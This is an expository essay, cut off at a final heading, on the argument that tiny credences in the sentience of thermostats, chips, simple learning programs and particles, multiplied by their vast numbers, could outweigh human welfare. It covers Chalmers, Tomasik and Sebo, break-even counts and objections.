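# The argument that small credences in the sentience of simple systems outweigh every other moral concern

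## The argument from tiny credences and vast numbers

The swamping argument in moral philosophy concerns things that almost certainly feel nothing, such as thermostats, computer processors, simple learning programs and physical particles. Nobody can prove that a thermostat cannot suffer, so a careful person might put the chance at one in a million, or one in a trillion, rather than at zero. There are a great many such systems, and if there are enough of them, the tiny chance multiplied by their number comes to more than the welfare of all humans and animals together. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible would then seem to have reason to attend to circuits or atoms before people.

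The argument draws on ethics, the philosophy of mind, and decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty. Some writers mainly concerned with reducing suffering have accepted its conclusion. Others take the conclusion as evidence that a premise is false, or propose ignoring probabilities below some cutoff.

Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience. A toothache has negative valence, and relief from it has positive valence. A creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient in this sense. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten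 chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10.

### The premises and the formula

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Very simple systems, such as thermostats or particles, might be sentient.
2. That possibility deserves a credence above zero, however small.
3. Welfare adds up across individuals, so that many small amounts can exceed one large amount.
4. We should weigh outcomes by their expected value.
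5. The systems are so numerous that their expected welfare exceeds that of all humans and animals.
6. So, other things being equal, these systems take priority over humans and animals.

The arithmetic behind the fifth premise is one multiplication:

expected welfare = N × p × w

Here N is the number of systems, p is the credence that systems of that kind are sentient, and w is the welfare each would have if it were, on a scale where a typical human counts as 1. If the systems mostly suffer, w is negative and more of them would be bad, but how much they matter depends on the size of w, not its sign. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses a similar formula for "net suffering risk", which multiplies the probability that a type of AI system is conscious by the number of such systems and the degree of suffering they might undergo. The paper uses the formula to support moral consideration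 for systems with a "non-negligible" chance of consciousness. The swamping argument has no such restriction and is specifically about chances that most people would call negligible.

Suppose there are 10^20 systems of some kind, the credence that they are sentient is one in a million (10^-6), and each would, if sentient, have a millionth (10^-6) of a human's welfare. In expectation, the systems then matter as much as 10^20 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^8, or a hundred million, people.

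The total in the toy case is still only a little over one per cent of that for the roughly eight billion people alive. To match all of them, 10^20 systems would need a product of credence and welfare of about 8 × 10^-11 each, some eighty times higher than in the toy case. This break-even value falls as the number of systems grows. With 10^22 systems, the same one-in-a-million guesses already yield more than humanity's total. A small credence therefore isn't enough to defeat the argument, because for any fixed credence p and welfare w above zero, a large enough number of systems will outweigh everything else. But a credence above zero isn't enough to establish the argument either, without an estimate of how many systems there are.

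The same calculation works with much less exotic inputs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its population, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. There are about 10^19 insects. If they are 10% likely to have a millionth of human sentience, the panel would have about a hundred insect representatives for every human one. Many people would find that result hard to accept, but people act on 10% risks every day. The argument for thermostats and electrons uses credences many orders of magnitude lower, and the lower the credence, the more the argument depends on the fourth premise.

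The figure of 10^8 in the toy case is an average over two very different outcomes. If the 10^20 systems are all of one design, whatever would make one of them sentient is present in the others too, so most likely all or none of them are sentient, rather than a mix. There is a 999,999 in a million chance that no welfare is at stake, and a one in a million chance that the welfare at stake equals that of 10^14 humans. An insurer who covers a million houses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire, can count on roughly a thousand fires, so the average is also a good forecast. In the toy case it is not, and a person who devoted a career to the welfare of these systems would in all likelihood have helped no one.

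Decision theorists use "fanaticism" as a neutral technical term for the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value can outweigh any sure, modest value. The view follows from ranking options by expected value when there is no limit on how much value can be at stake.

### What happens inside the systems

An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms, and at a set temperature it breaks an electrical contact and the boiler stops. When the room cools, the strip bends back and the boiler starts again. In *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) counts only three information states in a thermostat that also runs an air conditioner: one leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. The thermostat keeps no record of yesterday's temperature, and no part of it represents the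 room or the people in it.

A processor is a chip with up to billions of transistors, tiny switches that pass or block a current. Small groups of transistors form gates. One common type outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. On each tick of an internal clock, voltages pass through the gates and settle into a new pattern. Over one or more ticks, the chip fetches an instruction such as "add these two numbers", carries it out and stores the result. The hardware performs addition the same way in a payroll program as in a video game.

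A simple reinforcement learner is a program that changes its behaviour in response to a number called the reward. Suppose it can press a left or a right button. It stores a running estimate of the reward from each button and usually presses the one with the higher estimate. Its learning consists entirely of moving the pressed button's estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward it has just received, which takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. For example, if it presses the left button when that button's estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 0.55.

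In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes an even simpler system, a program with a stored variable called "mood". The program outputs "smile" if the variable is "happy" and "cry" if it is "sad". In a loose sense, the program consults its own emotions before it acts, and Tomasik asks whether that makes it conscious. Renaming the variable "x" and the outputs "1" and "2" would not change how the program runs, but it would remove most of any slight inclination to say yes.

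### Where the argument came from

The thermostat is part of this debate largely because of Chalmers, who asked what it is like to be one in his 1996 book. He was exploring the idea that information has both a physical and an experiential side. If that holds for all information, then experience is present wherever information is, including in a thermostat. To make this seem less strange, he considered progressively simpler systems. Mice probably have experiences, and so do lizards, fish and slugs, though simpler ones. Experience could stop somewhere between a slug and a thermostat, but Chalmers thought that any particular stopping point would look arbitrary. A thermostat's experience would consist of three states that differ from one another but have no further structure, and the thermostat would have no thoughts, concepts or sense of self. Rocks and electrons also have states that make a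 causal difference, so they would have experience associated with them too.

In a separate commentary on Dan Lloyd's "What is it Like to Be a Net?", Chalmers argued that it is hard to say what thermostats and small neural networks lack that experience requires. Both take an input, transform it quickly and produce an output, which seems too little for experience. But the ability to report an experience is too strict a test, because dogs and cats would fail it. The ability to think about one's own mental states seems to be a matter of reflection rather than experience itself. Complexity matters only through what it enables a system to do, so appealing to it leaves open which ability experience requires.

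Chalmers was cautious about this. In the 1995 article *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he raised the conscious thermostat with a "perhaps" and a question mark, and in the book he described the whole issue as very much open. When he discussed the thermostat, he did not ask whether its experience might be pleasant or painful, or what anyone ought to do about it. He gave later writers a reason to keep the credence above zero, but the ethical part of the argument came from elsewhere.

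Tomasik raised the argument in an email in the summer of 2006, which he later reproduced on his website, Reducing Suffering. He had just learned of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in the fundamental constituents of the physical world, from an article by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. He asked whether panpsychism, if it has a nonzero probability, might significantly affect calculations of expected utility. If every chunk of matter larger than 1,000 cubic centimetres were conscious, he reasoned, there would be many orders of magnitude more nonliving consciousness than living consciousness. He also suggested that, because nobody has any idea what it is like to be a rock, perhaps the expected effect of any action on the welfare of rocks is zero. In that case, the possibility that rocks are conscious would not affect the calculations.

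Tomasik later decided that this way out was too quick, since a little more thought might turn up a reason to think that happiness and suffering in matter are not perfectly balanced. During 2014 he came to hold a kind of panpsychism, and his essay on suffering in fundamental physics gives the argument its most extreme form. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, against some 10^10 humans, so if a hydrogen atom has even 10^-70 of a person's sentience, the total sentience of hydrogen matches that of humanity. He opens the essay by warning that it is sincere, though it might seem absurd. Anders Sandberg told him that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had also wondered whether a small chance of consciousness in physics might dominate a utilitarian's calculations.

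Tomasik's mature position differs from the argument set out above. He now treats panpsychism as an attitude towards physical processes rather than a hypothesis that is either true or false, and the small number he attaches to an atom expresses how much he cares about it, not how likely it is to feel something. But he holds that readers who think of consciousness as an all-or-nothing fact face the same problem in the form of the swamping argument proper, because they should still give some nonzero probability to consciousness being present in the simplest physical events.

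The argument entered academic ethics as "Pascal's bugging", the philosopher Jeff Sebo's name for an implication of utilitarianism that he described in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023). He started from classical utilitarianism, which he divided into three claims: only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total, and we ought to bring about the best outcome we can. He added that we cannot at present rule out sentience in insects, microbes or AI systems, because nobody has direct access to any mind but their own. He suggested that the hard test for utilitarians is a being with, say, a one in a hundred million chance of sentience, rather than a 10% chance. If there are enough such beings, utilitarianism combined with standard decision theory can require us to favour them, even if each would have almost no welfare. His main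 examples were microbes and nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, but the same reasoning extends to even less likely candidates, such as thermostats and atoms.

The name plays on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A stranger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You doubt it and refuse, so the stranger keeps raising the offer. Each promise is less believable than the last, but if the sums grow faster than your credence shrinks, the expected value of handing over the $10 eventually becomes positive. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the puzzle as a finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to act as if God exists because the possible reward is heaven and the possible loss is finite.

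Sebo compared the microbe case with a variant of the mugging in which the prize is a vast population of happy people in the far future. Those people would certainly be sentient but are very unlikely ever to exist, whereas the microbes certainly exist and the doubt is about whether they are sentient, which is very unlikely. Sebo observed that the mathematics is the same in both cases. The two kinds of doubt can also combine, as when an action has a tiny chance of creating vast numbers of future microbes, each with a tiny chance of sentience.

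The mugging and the bugging share their mathematics, but one natural reply to the mugger doesn't work against the bugging. The reply is that the mugger's promise is suspicious because anyone can name a large number, so your credence in it should fall at least as fast as the number rises. The number of atoms or worms, however, comes from physics and biology, and nobody has inflated it to extract money. Nor is their large number evidence that they feel nothing.

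### Where the argument might fail

A critic needs to refute only one step of the argument. The numbers are the easiest to check, and some kinds of system may be too few to outweigh humanity at any believable credence. The credence in the sentience of simple programs and basic physics may also turn out to rest on little more than our inability to rule it out. And even if an electron has some experience, that experience may be neither good nor bad for it, which would make w, and therefore the product, zero.

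Other objections concern the credence itself. One could reject regularity, the principle that every possibility must get a credence above zero, and hold that the right credence in a suffering thermostat is zero. One could keep the credence but adopt a probability threshold and disregard possibilities below it when making decisions. Or one could defend a structural criterion, on which sentience requires a minimum kind of organisation, and show that thermostats and processors lack it.

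A critic who grants the credence can still dispute the size of w, the welfare capacity of a system, meaning how much better or worse off it can be per unit of time relative to a human. As systems get simpler, welfare capacity might shrink faster than their numbers grow. The conclusion may also be true but make no practical difference, because no one knows what would make things go better for an atom. The bluntest response is a reductio, which rejects the premises as a set because they imply something absurd, even if no one can say which one is false.

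## Which systems are numerous enough to outweigh everything else

The break-even value for a class of systems is the number of humans divided by the number of systems. Tomasik's figure of 10^-70 for hydrogen atoms comes from this division, with humanity rounded up to 10^10. His essay on Reducing Suffering also counts 10^19 insects and 10^30 bacteria, which gives break-even values of 10^-9 and 10^-20.

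Insects reach the 10^-9 needed to outweigh people with a credence of one in a thousand and a millionth of a human's welfare, and many people would give them more than that. Bacteria reach their 10^-20 with a ten-billionth of a human's welfare and a credence of one in ten billion, roughly the chance of correctly calling 33 coin tosses in a row. Splitting the atoms' 10^-70 evenly in the same way gives a credence of 10^-35, about the chance of calling 116 tosses in a row. Nobody has practice in telling a credence of that size from one a million times smaller, yet that difference can determine whether atoms outweigh people.

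The comparison with atoms is also uneven because it counts humans on one planet but atoms across the observable universe. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so on Earth alone the break-even value rises to 10^-40. One human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, which would together outweigh the person if each had more than about 10^-28 of a human's expected welfare. These corrections raise the break-even value by dozens of orders of magnitude, but it remains far below any credence that people use in ordinary life.

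### Thermostats, processors and other whole devices

Thermostats and processors are the standard examples in this debate, but there are surprisingly few of them. The number of thermostats can be roughly estimated by counting machines that cool or heat to a set temperature. *The Role of Refrigeration in the Global Economy* (Dupont 2019) estimates that about 5 billion refrigeration, air-conditioning and heat-pump systems are in operation worldwide. That gives a break-even value of 2. A credence cannot exceed 1, so even someone certain that all these machines were sentient would have to assign each of them twice the welfare of a human to reach that value. Boilers and ovens have thermostats too, but ten times as many devices would only lower the value to 0.2.

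Processors are more common. Customers of Arm, a British company whose designs are used in nearly all smartphones, have shipped more than 350 billion chips based on those designs, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). The figure includes chips discarded long ago and excludes rival designs. Without adjustment, it gives a break-even value of about 0.03. Microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside cars, appliances and medical instruments, give a similar value. A market-research report, *Global MCU Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, puts 2024 sales at about 43 billion. If sales had held steady at that level and each unit worked for ten years, about 430 billion would be in use, giving a break-even value of about 0.02. Both assumptions are rough, and the two totals can't be added together because many microcontrollers are also Arm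 chips.

The chips that run advanced AI are far scarcer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the world had about 16 million "H100-equivalents" in operation at the end of 2025, out of some 20 million sold. The H100 is the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the unit measures computing capacity by peak 8-bit operations per second, so one newer chip may count as several. If we still treat each equivalent as one system, the break-even value is about 600.

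If each Arm chip has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and would have a millionth of a person's welfare if it were, as the toy case guesses, all 350 billion chips would count for about a third of one person. Matching humanity would take 10^22 devices, or a trillion for every person alive. Raising the welfare figure doesn't help much, because at the same credence each chip would need the welfare of nearly 30,000 people for the chips together to match humanity. The swamping argument therefore fails for whole devices because there are too few of them, and anyone who wants to apply it to machines has to count something smaller.

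### Transistors, operations and program runs

Transistors are the obvious candidate. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, cites industry analyst Jim Handy's estimate that manufacturers had made 13 sextillion (1.3 × 10^22) since 1947. Handy's figure for 2014 was 2.9 sextillion. More recently, the magazine Alta Journal put production at 20 trillion per second or more, which is at least about 6 × 10^20 a year. That minimum seems low, since the increase between Handy's two estimates implies an average of about 80 trillion per second. Projecting these two rates forward from 2018 gives a total of between about 2 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^22 by the end of 2026, or more if output has grown.

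Even with the 2018 total, the break-even value is about 8 × 10^-13, and the toy guesses now yield the equivalent of 13 billion people. The table compares transistors with the other classes. Its last column uses the same one-in-a-million guesses for every row. These are too low for insects and too high for atoms, but keeping them constant isolates the effect of the number of systems in each class.

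| Class | Number | Break-even value | Equivalent in people, if credence and welfare are each one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in operation, in H100-equivalents | 1.6 × 10^7 | 600 | 0.00002 |
| Cooling and heat-pump systems (stand-in for thermostats) | 5 × 10^9 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Arm chips ever shipped | 3.5 × 10^11 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Microcontrollers, assuming a ten-year life | 4.3 × 10^11 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
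| Insects | 10^19 | 10^-9 | 10 million |
| Transistors ever made, to 2018 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^-13 | 13 billion |
| Bacteria | 10^30 | 10^-20 | 10^18 |
| Hydrogen atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 | 10^-70 | 10^68 |

An operation is over in a moment, while an insect or a transistor persists, so operations should be compared with a fixed length of human life. In each second, humanity lives through 10^10 human-seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 16 million of them could perform about 3 × 10^22. For the world's AI chips to match the world's people, the welfare in each operation, multiplied by the credence, would have to be 3 × 10^-13 of the welfare in one human-second. The required fraction is somewhat higher in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak.

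The same capacity limits the number of simple learning programs. The two-button learner described earlier needs three arithmetic operations per update, so the AI chips of 2025 could in principle make about 10^22 updates per second if they did nothing else. If each update counts separately, the break-even value is about 10^-12. If we instead count each running program as one system, and each makes a billion updates per second, the same hardware doing the same computation could run only 10^13 learners, and the break-even value rises to 10^-3.

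The swamping argument therefore needs a premise about what to count, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. An Nvidia processor mentioned in Alta Journal has 208 billion transistors, so it is one system or 208 billion depending on the unit. Tomasik concedes that his claim that physical operations are the most numerous things in the universe depends on how we define "things". Smaller units raise the count but are usually worse candidates for sentience, since a single transistor only switches, whereas a thermostat regulates something. Whether welfare shrinks faster than the numbers grow is a question for later. It would also be unfair to count the parts of a machine but not those of a person, and a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, contains nearly 300 million groups the size of a nematode's entire nervous system. Tomasik would sum over every level, valuing both the parts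 and the whole. He calls even this a makeshift, because he thinks the universe is one big whole and that dividing it into separate bearers of welfare is ultimately a mistake.

### Below the atom

Once the unit is open to choice, the count can include units smaller than atoms. A hydrogen atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and the Planck length, below which distance may lose its meaning, is about 10^-35 metres. Some physicists suggest that space comes in "pixels" of roughly that size. If so, each hydrogen atom would contain about 10^75 pixels, and the break-even value for a pixel would be around 10^-145, counting only the pixels inside hydrogen atoms.

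Tomasik gives a general reason to expect either elementary particles or a single mind as large as everything that exists to dominate. If we plot the total suffering at each scale against size, he suggests, the highest point is likely to lie at one end of the graph, because a curve needs a more complicated shape to peak in the middle. He offers this as a weak argument, and it is weak because the total at each scale is the number of systems, which falls with size, multiplied by a credence and a welfare that presumably rise with size. This product can easily peak at an intermediate size, depending on how steeply each factor changes.

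### Vacuum fluctuations and the long run

One possible objection is that a particle matters far less than 10^-70 as much as a human, so people still outweigh atoms. Tomasik grants this for the present but argues that physics would outweigh minds in the long run because it lasts so much longer.

Tomasik generously assumes that intelligent computation, which needs matter, will continue until all protons and neutrons have decayed. The longest estimate he cites for this is 10^200 years. Empty space will remain afterwards. It has a small energy of its own, about 10^-9 joules per cubic metre, and in the usual picture short-lived "virtual" particles constantly appear in it and vanish, a process called vacuum fluctuation. He reasons that if ordinary particles have some tiny moral weight, virtual ones presumably do too. On the most widely accepted forecast, in which the universe keeps expanding and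 cooling, the fluctuations never stop.

Comparing a finite period with an endless one would make the ratio infinite, so he picks a finish line. By one estimate, a chance fluctuation will set off a new big bang after something like 10^(10^(10^56)) years. Dividing that by the time allowed for minds gives

10^(10^(10^56)) ÷ 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200)

The exponent on the right is a 1 followed by 10^56 zeros, minus 200, and subtracting the 200 makes no visible difference. For the same reason, it hardly matters how much more valuable the minds are. If a year of intelligent computation were worth 10^1,000,000 times as much as a year of fluctuations, the exponent would fall by only a million.

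Tomasik considers a reader who thinks that consciousness is all-or-nothing and gives a pair of virtual particles a probability of only 10^(-10^(10^55)) of having it. Even then, the fluctuations dominate. A nonzero credence small enough to bring them level with the minds would have more zeros after the decimal point than the observable universe has atoms, so zero is the only credence that a person could write out in full and still avoid the conclusion. With atoms, one can at least dispute whether the product of credence and welfare is above 10^-70.

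In the same picture of the future, random fluctuations would, given enough time, occasionally assemble a whole working brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Tomasik cites an estimate of about 10^(10^50) years for the first one, far shorter than the wait for a new big bang. Even someone who cared only about human-like experience would then have to conclude that nearly all of it occurs in random fluctuations. Tomasik at first took this as a sign that something was wrong with the physics, since if most observers were Boltzmann brains, we should expect to be one, with disordered experiences. He withdrew that objection in 2015 after adopting a different theory of how to reason about one's own place in the universe, but he still considered it an open question whether such brains will keep appearing forever.

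### Doubts about the physics

Vacuum fluctuations may not happen in the way the argument assumes. Tomasik reports a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues about the cold, empty, expanding space that our universe is approaching. Decoherence makes a quantum system behave as though it were in one definite state, but it requires surroundings that the system can disturb. Empty space in equilibrium has no such surroundings, so on this view its quantum state doesn't change, and nothing in it appears or disappears. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has endorsed the idea. Tomasik has the impression, but isn't sure, that it would mean the far future contains no virtual particles.

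The proposal weakens the argument less than one might expect for anyone who strictly follows expected value. Suppose we are 99.9999% confident that Carroll and his colleagues are right. The remaining one-in-a-million chance subtracts only six from an exponent of 10^(10^56). The objection therefore helps only someone willing to disregard the small probability that it is mistaken, and that person could have disregarded the sentience of particles in the first place. Tomasik says only that the case becomes "less of a slam dunk". He then relies on ordinary matter, which already vastly outnumbers minds, and on the likelihood that space with real physical activity in it will long outlast any computer. That argument must again meet the break-even values for atoms, which are open to dispute in a way that the long-run ratio is not.

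Tomasik also thinks it reasonably likely that we are digital minds in a simulation run by another civilisation. To save computing power, the designers would probably simulate the minds in detail and the physics only roughly, adding individual particles only where researchers examined them. Most of the 10^80 atoms would then not exist. But the computers running the simulation would belong to a real universe with plenty of physics, so the simulation hypothesis mainly casts doubt on how much physics we can affect. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) warns against trusting any simple argument that one action is 10^30 times as important as another. However, he allows in the same paper that suffering in physics could outweigh everything else if there were a way to change physics permanently.

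The most basic doubt is about what to count. Carroll argues that the universe is made of fields, and that a particle is a disturbance in a field, like a wave in the ocean. Philosophers of physics have not settled on this or any rival interpretation, and scientists have often discarded entities they once took to be real. If an electron is a disturbance in a single field that extends through all of space, it is unclear whether electrons are an enormous number of possible subjects or parts of just one. Tomasik accepts that adding up the experiences of fields makes less intuitive sense than adding up those of separate individuals, and that utilitarian methods of summing welfare may need revision. Physicists could agree on every equation without settling whether the N in the formula should be 10^80 or 1, so this doubt, unlike those about fluctuations and simulations, may not be a matter of probability.

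## The case that simple programs and basic physical processes suffer

The number of programs or atoms matters only if there is some reason to think they might suffer. Tomasik points to their similarity to animals, which is a stronger reason than the lack of proof that they don't suffer. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* he argues that sentience comes in degrees, depending on the number and complexity of the welfare-relevant operations a mind performs. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of operations in animal brains that, unlike addition, matter to how well an animal's life goes. He concludes that present-day programs of this kind deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral concern.

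The best-supported step in the argument is that some simple programs resemble brains. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain track the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many learning programs also compute this difference.

### One update of a simulated mouse

One program that Tomasik cites moves a simulated mouse through a maze. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, running into a wall brings −1, and every ordinary move brings −0.1. Suppose the program uses temporal-difference learning, a standard method that stores an estimate, V, of the future reward to expect from each square. After every move it calculates an error:

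δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the square the mouse was in and s′ is the square it is in now. The discount factor γ, say 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones.

Suppose the estimate for the current square is 0.5, and the mouse hits a wall and stays where it is. The error is −1 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.005. The program then adds a fraction of the error, say a tenth, to the estimate, which lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.4. It also lowers the mouse's tendency to make that move from that square.

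Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it and from learning about it. Tomasik suggests that the reward r corresponds to liking, the error δ to learning, and the tendencies to act to wanting. His evidence is that a trained animal's dopamine rises at the cue that predicts food, whereas the pleasure comes mainly from eating. On this reading, the −1 and the avoidance that follows from it together resemble pain. Tomasik doubts that we would care much about the number by itself.

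Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also equate reward with pleasure, but they define an agent's happiness as the error δ. Reward and error can have opposite signs. If the mouse makes an ordinary move to a square with an estimate of 0.7, the reward is −0.1 but the error is −0.1 + 0.693 − 0.5, or about +0.09. By these definitions, the move is slightly unpleasant, but the mouse is happy because things are going better than expected. Their own example is the reverse case, in which an airline passenger gets pleasure from a free drink but is unhappy because she hears at the same moment that the engines have failed.

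They had a technical reason for preferring δ. Suppose the mouse returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal and runs indefinitely, and a programmer adds 2 to every reward. Hitting a wall now earns 1, an ordinary move 1.9 and the goal 3. Every course of action gains equally, so the best route stays the same. If negative reward were pain, the programmer would have eliminated the mouse's pain just by changing three numbers, although the mouse would still learn to avoid walls. Tomasik finds this absurd, and the same argument undermines his own suggestion that researchers could make training more humane by using rewards instead of punishments. The error δ avoids this problem because it returns to its old value once the program has adjusted. Every estimate is then higher by 2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 200, and the error for hitting the wall is 1 + 0.99 × 200.5 − 200.5 = −1.005, as before.

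δ is also a poor measure of suffering because it depends on what an agent expects. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. By this measure, a mouse in a maze without chance events that had learned exactly where its moves led would be neither happy nor unhappy, even if it hit a wall at every turn. But people who know exactly how much a dental procedure will hurt still suffer during it. Daswani and Leike also compared their measure with the happiness that people reported while playing a gambling game on their phones. The average correlation was 0.56, against 0.59 for a running total of rewards, and they called the result inconclusive. They deliberately left aside whether an agent consciously feels any of this.

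A small activist group supported their work. In his 2014 paper, Tomasik wrote that a hypothetical organisation called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners (PETRL) would struggle to raise money by pointing to a faceless algorithm. Daswani, Leike, Daniel Filan and Buck Shlegeris, all students of the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, then helped to found a group with that name. According to EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*, Tomasik's paper inspired the group, which was most active in 2014 and 2015. A discussion titled *What ever happened to PETRL* dates its last blog post to December 2015.

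Researchers have since looked for something like pleasure and pain in much more complex systems. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies of language models. In one, Han and colleagues trained a small model on a maze much like the mouse's, with a penalty, a prize and a small deduction for each step, and reported an internal "functional welfare axis". Williams argues that the studies found internal states that influence behaviour but didn't adequately distinguish valence from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Even a state with the full functional role of valence might not be conscious, so it would not be enough for sentience. *The Pain Axis* (2026) similarly separates pain-like states in language models from suffering, which plausibly requires conscious experience. The mouse program only learns to avoid a penalty, which is a small part of what valence does in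 an animal.

### Programs that do not learn

Tomasik answers the worry about consciousness by arguing that small programs can crudely meet the requirements of leading theories. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition among the brain's processes and is broadcast to the rest of the brain. Tomasik imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It broadcasts whichever reading departs most from its usual reward, uses the signal to adjust its behaviour and keeps a log that it can report from. He calls the robot marginally sentient, though he expects most people to disagree.

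But he also notes that a programmer can write a trivial system that passes almost any single test. Some animals seem to show self-awareness by touching a mark on their face that they see in a mirror, but a robot could do the same with a mark detector and a rule to raise its arm. He proposes applying many tests and treating a system that passes only some of them as less conscious. A sceptic could instead conclude that a system can easily pass the mirror test without self-awareness, so the robot's success gives no reason to think it is even slightly self-aware. Similarly, the sensor robot may show only that a one-sentence summary of global workspace theory leaves out most of what matters in a brain.

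Learning may not be necessary for moral concern either. Tomasik imagines an elderly woman whose brain can no longer update its estimates of which actions bring rewards. She could still be a friend and talk about her experiences, and we would still care about her. He concludes that goal-directed systems might matter even if they have never learned anything. This would extend some concern to thermostats, route planners and programs that plan database searches.

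Tomasik's most familiar examples are video game characters. In *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, published on Reducing Suffering, he writes that if human sentience is a boulder, theirs might be a grain of sand. Some characters have hit points, a number that falls when they are injured, and a few choose moves solely to keep it from falling. He distinguishes them from an actor who pretends to die, because the characters really do lose hit points. His simplest examples are the Goombas of *Super Mario Bros.*, which walk in one direction until they meet an obstacle and then turn round, and he concedes that a bouncing ball is arguably more complicated.

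Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* extends the idea to parts of programs. A subroutine is a section of code that does one job, such as sorting a list, and Tomasik suggests we can think of it as a tiny agent with one goal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) gives automated stock trading as a present-day example of a somewhat conscious system. It also discusses whether the routine processes of a future superintelligence might deserve concern.

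At this scale it is hard to say what would count as suffering. Suppose 20 processes write to the same part of a disk, one after another. The first 19 have their work overwritten, so frustration seems to outnumber satisfaction by 19 to one. But if each process wanted only that something be written there, all of them got what they wanted. Similarly, a program that searches for the shortest route between two points usually succeeds, which might make it happy, but it spends almost all of its running time without having found the route. Tomasik presents these as competing interpretations and doesn't claim to know which is right.

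In 2014 he guessed that a fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more per update than a learning program. But a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He admitted that he had made up the figure, and he thought insects were by far the greater concern.

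### From reflexes to electrons

A hot stove triggers a reflex that pulls a hand away, and two protons placed close together push each other apart. In his Reducing Suffering essay on physics, Tomasik points out that both can be described abstractly as withdrawing when a certain condition holds. The reflex is far more complicated, but he sees no point at which a process becomes too simple to matter.

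Many people would say they don't care about an unconscious reflex either. Tasimik asks them to add effects throughout the brain, so that the burn becomes "neurally famous", and then to imagine proton repulsion that disturbs many nearby systems and leaves lasting traces for physicists to find. The comparison is weakest here, because the kind of effect matters. A burn that reaches the rest of the brain captures attention and makes a person want the burning to stop. An avalanche also disturbs many nearby things and leaves traces, but that gives us no reason to think it is in pain.

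Evolution also supports the idea that there is no sharp line. If sentience had appeared all at once, wholly unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, which is unlikely because brains change very little from one generation to the next. But it doesn't follow that everything is sentient to some degree. Baldness has no exact threshold either, yet a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald.

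Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by a nervous system. Tomasik suggests that if we define it loosely as noticing and avoiding a stimulus, electrons do it very crudely. Photons carry the force between two electrons, so each in a sense receives information about the other and moves away. He finds similar behaviour in a washer on a string, which always hangs towards the Earth and falls back if someone lifts it. The philosopher John Searle had rejected such reasoning because it implies that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth, but Tomasik accepts that implication.

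Electrons are also attracted to protons, so if repulsion is pain, attraction might be pleasure. Tomasik isn't sure they differ morally, since any force might show that a particle is "dissatisfied" with its current state. Without other evidence, he expects aversion and seeking in physics to roughly balance. The mouse presented a similar puzzle, but its program changes after it hits a wall. Under the same conditions, an electron responds to the thousandth electron as it did to the first, so it shows nothing like learning from injury that would support the comparison with pain.

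Tomasik also argues that people dismiss suffering in physics for bad reasons. We care most about what we see every day, and most ethicists have studied little physics. We also tend to confuse size with complexity, although a transistor can store the same single bit as a ribbon tied round an oak tree. If insect-sized devices that crawled on the floor ran human minds, we would take care not to step on them. These points are a good answer to dismissing electrons because they are small. But the imagined devices matter because they preserve the whole organisation of a human brain, and electrons have nothing comparable.

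### When a tiny credence becomes a tiny degree of concern

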